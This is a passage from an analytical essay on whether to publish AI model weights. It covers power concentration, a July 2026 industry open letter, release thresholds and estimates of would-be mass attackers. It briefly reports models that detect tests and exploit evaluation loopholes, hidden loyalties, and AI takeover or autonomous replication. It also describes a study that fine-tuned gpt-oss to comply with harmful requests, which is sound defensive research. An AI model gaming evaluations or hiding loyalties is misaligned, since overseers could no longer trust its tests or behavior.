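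Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. None of these measures requires making a model publicly downloadable. A legislature, a court and a rival company could all have access to the same hosted model.

The claim that AI will enable a small group to seize a state is a forecast, as is the claim that it will enable one to cause mass death. AI systems cannot yet replace an army or a civil service, and the argument about seizing a state depends on governments one day letting them do so without adequate safeguards.

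### Loss of outside scrutiny

A company that controls access to a model controls who can look for its faults. It can decide which experiments to allow, change the model halfway through a study and close a critic's account. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same system. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He complains that the universities behind many of AI's founding breakthroughs now have essentially no access to the most advanced systems.

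Scrutiny of published weights is a limited check on power. It can't expose a different model that a company keeps for its own use. Even with the weights, researchers have no reliable way to find a hidden loyalty that affects a model's behavior only in rare circumstances. A company could also allow scrutiny without publishing the weights, by giving independent auditors full access on its premises, but someone other than the company would have to choose the auditors.

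### Option value on both sides

The decision to publish withheld weights later belongs to the developer, or to a government with authority over it, not to the people who would suffer from concentrated power. A developer or government that uses a decisive capability to gain more money, computing power and political influence may have less and less reason to publish, and others may be less and less able to force it to.

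That process could end in lock-in. Autocracies have often fallen because soldiers changed sides, the ruling group split or workers refused to keep the economy running. AI systems that did these people's work and stayed loyal could make a regime far more durable. If premature restriction led to such a regime, the mistake could be as permanent as premature release.

A developer gives up control of a dangerous model on the day it publishes the weights, but withholding the model for a year does not by itself lock in anyone's power. Lock-in would take many further steps, and citizens, courts and competitors could resist most of them. The argument from lock-in is therefore much stronger against a general and lasting policy of restriction than against delaying one model. Supporters of open release can answer that power accumulates gradually and that nobody will know which step was the last reversible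 one.

### The July 2026 open letter

American technology companies publicly argued against concentration in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the most capable in the world. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identifies the American model as Anthropic's Fable 5 and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

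The trade publication PPC Land summarises reporting that the Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who worried about innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had since left, and Kimi's success had strengthened those who wanted restrictions.

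The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. Twenty-five companies and groups initially signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and more than 270 signatories had joined by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei's reply disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open-weight models on safety grounds, and thinks the concern is reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

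The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, which prevents the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". They say open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. They also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that intruders can breach closed models, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that reliance on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

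Open release protects against single points of failure only if people develop and use different models. If thousands of companies build on the same open-weight model, a flaw in it affects all of them, and no central operator can repair every copy.

The letter covers cyberattacks but also leaves out biological weapons, the hardest case for its position. The signatories don't say whether any capability would be too dangerous to publish. Their worry about concentration is mainly commercial, and the letter contains no argument about coups or permanent tyranny.

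Many signatories stand to profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, as The Next Web points out, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers that customers use to run such models, and companies like DoorDash and Spotify could buy AI more cheaply. Cheap models tend to raise demand for chips and data centres. Open weights might therefore move power from the developers of closed models to the sellers of computing power, who are also few.

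Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed the letter. The Next Web noted that OpenAI and Google were missing at first and would gain from a crackdown on Chinese rivals, yet both signed within days. They gave up little by signing, however, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Some supporters of restriction also stand to gain from it. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser quoted by PPC Land, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

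### Surveillance and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's general remedies, extremely effective policing and strong global governance, would concentrate power far more than managed access to a few models would. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that these remedies could also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people, since its size depends on what people live through. He proposes that totalitarianism, both as a form of government and as an ideology, radicalises a significant fraction of it.

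He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and she comes to despise humanity. Years later, when she receives a message from an alien civilization at a secret radio base, she invites the aliens to invade.

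Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments add surveillance and policing step by step, society drifts towards totalitarianism, more people become radicalised, and the greater danger seems to justify still more surveillance. On this account, totalitarianism harms its subjects and also makes it more likely that one of them will try to destroy everything, so anyone who proposes mass surveillance has to weigh both the harm and the added risk.

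Whether the circle makes things worse overall depends on what share of attacks surveillance stops and how much the number of attackers grows. If surveillance stops half of all attacks, successful attacks become more common only if the number of attackers more than doubles, and if it stops nine in ten, the number must grow more than tenfold. The effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is large. Ćirković estimates neither quantity, and his evidence consists of a novel and political theorists' accounts of totalitarian movements. In the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by deep ecology, and Aum Shinrikyo, one of Bostrom's real examples, grew up in democratic Japan.

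Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework. He defends Bostrom against some critics, noting that the measures in Bostrom's paper are proportionate to the threat and that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary. Before anyone resorts to it, he wants governments to work on deradicalising people and researchers to map possible technologies in advance. Such a map would show which technologies are black balls, so that people could avoid developing them. He compares making the map to repairing a car, which a mechanic can do without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. A good map would also help to keep restrictions narrow, although attackers could use it if it became public.

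Ćirković's criticism applies less to managed access than to mass surveillance, since withholding a model's weights does not require watching people who never use it. But the operator of a hosted service can record what its users ask. If hundreds of millions of people confided in a few services and governments could read the records, managed access would give those governments some of the surveillance he fears. People who run a model on their own machines avoid this, and many of them could use models too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

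### Weights without computing power

Holding a model's weights gives a person less power than one might expect from the word "open". Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that he and others objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, making anyone with a copy "their own frontier lab". Instead, he says, people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. That is slightly too strong, since they can adapt the model by training it further at modest cost. But they cannot afford to train its successor, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski.

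Even running a large model takes expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. A government or company with 100,000 times as much computing power as a citizens' group can run roughly 100,000 times as many copies. Publishing the weights gives both sides the same model but leaves that ratio unchanged. The ratio would matter a great deal in work that benefits from many copies, such as searching software for weaknesses, producing propaganda or replacing a bureaucracy.

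Revenue also remains concentrated. Tech Policy Press cites a report by Mozilla, which signed the July letter, that found 79 per cent of developers build with open models. Those models account for about a third of usage but only 4 per cent of revenue. Revenue helps pay for the next generation of models, so open weights have spread the use of AI much more widely than the means of developing it.

Open weights can give people a fallback. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one. A business whose provider raises its prices or closes its account can manage with a model that is six months behind, but the same delay could be fatal to people resisting a coup by someone with the newest systems. The fallback also depends on a few developers continuing to publish, and in 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China. If Moonshot or its government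 decided to withhold the next model, users elsewhere could keep Kimi K3 but would have no right to its successor.

### What release gives to autocrats

A secret police force can download a model as easily as a dissident can, and it probably has more computers. It can use the model to read intercepted messages, identify opponents and write propaganda, and no company can close its account. Plotters could also retrain an open-weight model to obey one person. Open release may thus take away the operating company's ability to refuse an autocrat, when few others are still able to refuse.

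In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it remove safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the blacklisting, as PPC Land reports. Had Anthropic published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have run the model without the company's consent. Meta's experience suggests that a licence banning military use would have been a weak substitute for the power to refuse. Even when weights are private, though, one company's refusal protects people only if the government can't buy from a more compliant company.

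Open release matters less to the most powerful states, which can develop their own models or take control of companies in their territory. It would most benefit regimes and armed factions that have computers but can't train a frontier model. It would also bring some benefit to small democracies that want protection against being cut off by the United States or China.

A government that supports open AI does not necessarily oppose concentrated power. An authoritarian government can favour open models abroad because they weaken a rival's gatekeepers, while keeping tight control at home. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry* that, a week before the July letter, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and urged others to oppose overstretching the idea of national security.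 Analysts took this as a jab at American export controls.

### Other checks on gatekeepers

The British policy institute Chatham House calls concentrated power a fundamental risk of AI that only decentralised and democratised access can mitigate. That claim is too strong if "access" means access to weights, because several other measures could limit what gatekeepers do without putting the most dangerous models on the internet.

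Antitrust law is another way to check the power of AI companies. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority set out the risks to competition in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Such authorities can block mergers and stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals, but they are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won a ruling only in August 2024, a long time by the standards of AI. Antitrust law also does nothing about a government that abuses its own access to AI.

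Common technical standards can make it easier to leave a provider. O'Reilly cites the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications with outside tools and data. Anthropic created it, and it now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. When competing models can all use the same connections, a customer can switch without rebuilding everything, whether the weights are open or closed. The customer still needs another provider that will accept them.

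Public oversight could address many complaints about gatekeepers directly. A law could require companies to publish their criteria for access, tell users when they degrade a service, explain why they close an account and allow appeals to an independent body. Such a law would have forbidden Anthropic's silent changes without requiring open release. But a government could use its oversight to favour friends and punish critics, so the independent body would need protection from ministers as well as companies.

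Konwinski fears concentration but rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons in which public and philanthropic money would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power and access to advanced models. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest companies. Unlike releasing a model for download, the commons would provide the computing power most researchers lack, and it could keep a model with dangerous capabilities in a secure facility.

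All of these measures depend on institutions such as courts and regulators, which may fail just when somebody is seizing power. Downloaded weights keep working on any machine that can run them. Nobody can reverse an open release, which makes it valuable as a last resort but also very dangerous when the model can help with mass killing.

Having several independent gatekeepers would reduce the power of each. Suppose each gatekeeper refuses 20 per cent of legitimate users and admits 5 per cent of attackers. If there were five and their errors were independent, only about 0.03 per cent of legitimate users would be refused by all of them. But an attacker who tried all five would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting in, since one mistake is enough. Sharing information about rejected applicants would make it harder for attackers to keep trying, but it would also let one gatekeeper's unfair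 ban spread to the rest.

The gatekeepers would also have to be under different governments, since five American companies would all have to obey the same export order. Spreading them across several countries would protect users better against any one state, but each country would then depend on gatekeepers in the others to vet customers properly.

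## Positions that depend on what the model can do

Most people who write about open weights accept some rule under which a developer can publish a model that translates recipes but should withhold one that helps design pathogens. They disagree about how dangerous a model must be before its developer withholds it, which existing tools to compare it with, and who should decide. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can keep its risks under control. Applying this principle requires a more exact threshold. An AI safety researcher, the head of Anthropic, OpenAI, and two Chinese organisations acting jointly have each tried to define one.

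### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. By amateurs he meant people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out this ability in its closed model Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt still thought publishing such open models would probably do more good than harm, because it would help people prevent a later and much larger disaster in which AI systems escape human control.

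The figure of 100,000 is an average over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no such pandemic. Greenblatt based his estimate on a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He guessed that the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", compared with a world where no such model is open and the closed ones have good safeguards.

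A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths, not 100,000, so the other 70,000 must come from whatever "somewhat more" adds and from pandemics worse than COVID-19. A yearly chance of 0.33 per cent with 30 million deaths would give 100,000, and so would a chance of 0.2 per cent with an average of 50 million. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so rare and extreme events account for much of the average, and an average above 30 million is reasonable. He also thinks that a first attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have done in the United States. He doesn't say how much each of these adds. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, though he understands it to be similar to what relevant experts believe.

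The estimate would be hard to correct from experience. At 0.33 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years is only about 3 per cent. Greenblatt would therefore expect no such pandemic in the ten years after a release, and so would someone who thought the danger imaginary.

Greenblatt then weighs these deaths against the ordinary benefits of open weights. He values each death at between one and ten million dollars, to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so the yearly cost is between 100 billion and a trillion dollars. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent above what the same model would add as a hosted service. He doubts that they would, so if nothing else were at stake he would consider the release harmful on balance.

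His conclusion changes because of what he expects from later AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model, study its internal workings and examine it without its refusals, which helps them learn how to keep later systems under control. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might reduce other dangers, including a coup by people using AI.

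Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. He does not make the calculation himself, but one fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. A year of open release that killed 100,000 people would therefore save as many lives as it took if it reduced the later death toll by just one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure so small an effect, and release might even increase the later toll. Greenblatt concedes that open models could help outsiders to make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If later AI systems were expected to kill only 0.2 per cent of humanity, each year of release would have to reduce the toll by one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt says he would probably not accept the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks reasonably well.

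One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which will become dangerous later than the biggest ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models of 70 billion parameters and will probably move to somewhat larger ones, but he saw a substantial chance that further open models would make no real difference. He would also see much less benefit in open weights if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Companies could therefore address part of his case for release by improving that access, without publishing anything.

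Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models are more capable. One threshold is the ability to make AI research about 1.5 times faster, measured by algorithmic progress. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Publishing a model with either ability could directly increase the risk of takeover, which open release was meant to reduce. He also expects much higher risks from models that significantly accelerate research on biological weapons, because they could help people create new weapons as well as copy known ones. He is less certain about this than about AI research.

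He does not campaign for publishing models below those levels. He describes the deaths as "a large tax in blood", paid for an uncertain benefit. In his view, a company that published a model with a reasonable chance of significantly helping amateurs would be taking a unilateral and aggressive step, unless the decision had been made by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative and reasonably well-informed citizens' assembly. No such body decides on model releases today, so a company cannot use his estimate as permission to publish. The condition also addresses a problem the arithmetic leaves out, that the people who would die in the pandemic have not agreed to take the risk for everyone else.

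### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Amodei wants governments to require tests and to base their decisions on the results. In the July 2026 post from Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His first concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression at home. His second is the misuse of powerful models. He says the first danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its models' weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret for an army and a security service.

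He therefore sees little point in banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would not stop a foreign government from training a model, and people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any open or closed model is released, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

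This proposal needs to specify both the level of capability at which testing becomes compulsory and the test result that should stop a release. Amodei specifies neither. He writes that testing should reveal whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it, but tests can only measure a model's abilities. Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and two regulators could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result.

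Treating open and closed models equally also requires testing them differently. A company can test a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, because customers will use it that way, but a fair test of an open model has to examine the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make from it.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The publisher of an open model cannot correct a mistake after release, so it has only the test to rely on. The same rate of testing errors therefore justifies a stricter pass mark for open models than for closed ones, even if the law requires the same tests for both.

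Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks it might, since China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Until then, an American law would not cover the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. He would hold those developers back by denying them advanced chips and cracking down on large-scale distillation. These measures would also protect the lead of American companies, including his own. People who fear power in the hands of a few such companies would see that as a drawback, which he does not address in his post.

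### Marginal risk and the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after comparing it with models that people could already use. This marginal-risk test gives more weight to the risk a model's release would add than to how dangerous the model is in itself.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company went beyond its usual tests to investigate whether attackers could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also investigated whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions.

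Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiment behind these answers. They trained a version of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might obtain by tricking the hosted version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped with a further set of tests.

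| Compared with | How the specially trained gpt-oss-120b did in biology |
|---|---|
| o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests; about equal on average in the tests run with SecureBio |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better at finding errors in published laboratory protocols; three to five points better in the tests run with SecureBio |
| Kimi K2 | About equal on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print |
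| All three open models | About equal on long written answers about biological threats; clearly better at troubleshooting unpublished protocols |
| Human experts | Better than most on multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge; worse than the median expert at finding errors in published protocols |

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

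The margins between models were often tiny. In the experiment, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on practical knowledge, but in the model card, o3 scored higher than the release version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a 1.2-point gap in o3's favour and notes that the best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Publishing gpt-oss changed little partly because other companies had already published models that did nearly as well on such questions.

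Some of those models appeared while OpenAI was still testing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the specially trained version of gpt-oss generally did better. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were competitive with gpt-oss. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss had fallen within weeks because two other companies had released their models, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous.

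OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so its comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Test scores also leave out how easily people can run a model. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. In the formula for the chance of an attack, the scores help estimate q, an attacker's chance of success, but not N, the number of people able to use the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could distinguish models with similar scores, and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would have to take.

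Comparing an open model with a closed one can understate the risk that the open model adds. If the safeguards on a hosted model stop most attackers, a slightly weaker open model may still give them much that they could not get before. The comparison with o3 is therefore reassuring only to the extent that attackers could already obtain the knowledge o3 contains. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. OpenAI's comparison with other open models avoids this problem because anyone could download those.

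Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach as a "moving target", tied to the company's own framework and without external oversight. OpenAI did consult the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who reviewed its method and sent 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. But OpenAI chose which recommendations to follow, and its own Safety Advisory Group judged whether the model had reached the High level.

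### How small increases add up

A series of releases can create a large danger even if each adds little to the one before. Take the ten malicious users from the earlier example, and suppose that the first of ten open models gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of success and each later model raises that chance by one percentage point. The risk that at least one attack succeeds is about 10 per cent after the first release and about 63 per cent after the tenth. The tenth model raises the risk only from 59 to 63 per cent, so it looks safer than the first if judged by its marginal risk. A rule that permitted any release adding no more than ten percentage points would allow all ten.

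*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the choice of baseline that produces this result. A developer using a post-AI baseline compares its model with the most dangerous models already available, while one using a pre-AI baseline compares its model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. In the example, the second release would show a risk of 18 per cent against a pre-AI baseline and would fail the ten-point rule. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

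A pre-AI baseline is also flawed, because it would assign a risk of 63 per cent to an eleventh model that is no better than the tenth, even though withholding it would protect nobody once the tenth is public. Developers need the post-AI baseline to see what their decision would change, while governments need the pre-AI baseline to see how much danger has built up and whether they must improve their defences.

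GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from an AI policy research institute, examines companies that might relax their precautions because a competitor has weaker ones. They may wrongly conclude that this adds no risk. If accidents increase with the number of users, for example, a second careless company adds its own accidents to those of the first. The brief also warns that small increases in risk can go unnoticed until they have accumulated (a "boiling frog" effect), and that one company's defection can lead many others to lower their standards at once. GovAI does not want this way of judging risk to become best practice without much more analysis and public debate.

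A blunter forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so on a naive count each accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total risk, which is not negligible if the total is intolerable. This division does not work for open models with the same abilities. If ten companies have each published an equally dangerous model, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the marginal risk of each is close to zero while the total is large. The post also argues that developers should coordinate not to build AI that poses unacceptable risks, and that accepting marginal risk as an excuse discourages them from doing so. The case of open models strengthens this objection, because the ten companies could have prevented the danger only by acting together.

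Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, saying that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Otherwise, a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels without any clear jump. OpenAI's first question about gpt-oss set an absolute limit, since the model had to stay below High whatever rival models could do. The objection about small increases therefore counts more against a rule based on marginal risk alone than against the decision to release gpt-oss. The limit will matter more as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

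### Exposure and societal resilience

The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI weighs a model's dangers against society's ability to cope with them. Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess four things:

- The deployment environment (E) is where and under what rules people will use the model, and who can oversee them.
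- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless users and faults in the model.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.
- Societal resilience (R) is society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three, E, T and C, together determine how much risk a release creates, and the release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the factors and call for a holistic judgement. They expect the answer to change over time, so a model that would be too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly.

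Some of these positions set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a published model reaches everybody, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company. These groups also help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no technical skill to download.

The formula for successful attacks gives a rough estimate of how much lower the threshold for open models might be. Suppose ten attackers want to use a model that would give each of them a 10 per cent chance of success. If a hosted service keeps out nine of them, the risk of a successful attack is 10 per cent. If the developer publishes the model, all ten can use it, and the risk is about 63 per cent. To keep the risk at 10 per cent, the developer could publish only a model that gave each attacker a 1 per cent chance,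 so the open model's limit, measured by q, is one tenth of the closed model's. If the hosted service kept out only half of the attackers, the open model's limit would be half of the closed model's. The gap therefore depends on how well managed access works.

After the assessment, a developer places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects |
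| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and by hosting sites | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while evaluating the weights for release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from the usual treatment of closed models, because developers cannot enforce customer checks and filters once a model has been downloaded. Tse and colleagues therefore give the developer several ways to delay or limit the download, citing Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences elsewhere in society can help.

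Societal resilience is the most original part of the framework and probably the hardest to apply. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Resilience also varies between countries, while published weights reach all of them. A rich state with good laboratories and vaccine stockpiles might cope with a risk that would overwhelm a poor one, and an infectious disease could spread from the poor state to the rich one. A developer that judged a model by its own country's resilience would be accepting a risk on behalf of other countries.

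Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a release. A model that exceeds the best closed models requires the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them requires standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. This ranking could mislead if the closed models have already become very dangerous, because an open model well behind them might still help a novice build a weapon. The framework's red lines would rule out such a release, but only if the lighter evaluation detected the danger. Tse and colleagues do tell developers to check periodically whether a series of individually acceptable releases has changed where the threshold should be.

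Tse and colleagues leave AI systems escaping human control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Greenblatt's argument depends almost entirely on this risk. He thinks open weights reduce it now but will increase it once models are more capable. If open weights have no effect on it, his estimate leaves 100,000 expected deaths a year with no comparable benefit.

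### One dangerous model, before and after a rival's release

The positions conflict most clearly over a model that significantly helps amateurs make a known biological weapon when no open model can yet do so. Such a model would fail OpenAI's first test for gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues would suspend its release if it crossed their biological red line. Greenblatt would expect the release to cause many deaths but probably save more lives, and he would not want the company to decide alone whether to release it. Amodei's tests should reveal what the model can do, but his post leaves open whether a government should then forbid publication.

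Suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model first. Someone who looked only at marginal risk would see little reason to withhold the second. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is for moving from no such open models to some, so the first release would already account for most of those deaths. The second model would probably add little to the research benefits either. The Chinese framework would still place it in the red zone, even though Tse and colleagues agree that copying an ability that is already cheap and accessible adds minimal risk. Suspending the second release would prevent few attacks, but if developers expected one another to respect the red line, each would have less reason to fear that a rival would publish first.

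## How many people would attack, and how much AI helps them

Every rule about when to withhold a model depends on guesses about the quantities in the formula for successful attacks: the fraction of people who would attempt mass murder (m), the chance that one of them succeeds with the model's help (q), and the number of people who can use the model (N). Nobody has measured any of these well, but records of past attackers help us estimate m, experiments with novices help us estimate q, and the cost of computing limits N.

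### What Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to do

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Bostrom gives as an example, wanted to kill on a vast scale. It had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, hundreds of millions of dollars, and members trained in medicine, chemistry and biology. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax it released was a harmless strain used to vaccinate livestock. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on three commuter rail lines in Tokyo during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

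Al-Qaeda had a smaller programme. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, recruited trained biologists to work on anthrax in Afghanistan. The American-led invasion of 2001 ended the work, and investigators found no sign that the group had obtained a virulent strain. In a 1999 memo, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. If he was right, public warnings about a weapon can lead more people to seek it.

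Anthrax sent through the post killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the writer was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

The groups that wanted mass death lacked the skill to cause it with biology, and the one attacker who had the skill seems to have had a smaller aim. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario requires only five semi-skilled people and a year of work. Aum had far more people, money and time but still failed, so q was very low for a determined group in the 1990s. But Aum also shows that such groups exist, and they would benefit most from a model that supplied the missing expertise.

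### Rarity and imitation

Mass-casualty terrorism is rarer than the ease of crude attacks would suggest. Lorries and petrol are available almost everywhere, yet very few people use them to kill strangers. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, offered the explanation that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. A political movement that kills too many people loses supporters. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, showed that some groups do not think this way, but most still have limited aims.

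Crude attacks are imperfect evidence about m, because a person who would destroy a city might not bother to kill ten people with a lorry. People who already have dangerous skills are a closer comparison. Up to 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, according to an estimate cited in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). As far as anyone knows, none of these researchers has used those skills for an attack.

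That record is reassuring about scientists, but it is weak evidence that m is as low as one in a million. At that rate, 30,000 people would include only 0.03 attackers on average, so we would expect to see none. If one researcher in 10,000 were willing to attack, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none among 30,000, so the record cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, a value of m up to a hundred times the one in the earlier table. Researchers also differ from the general public because they have spent years in institutions where colleagues might notice a dangerous person. They may also have had no virus worth releasing, which would keep even a willing attacker from trying.

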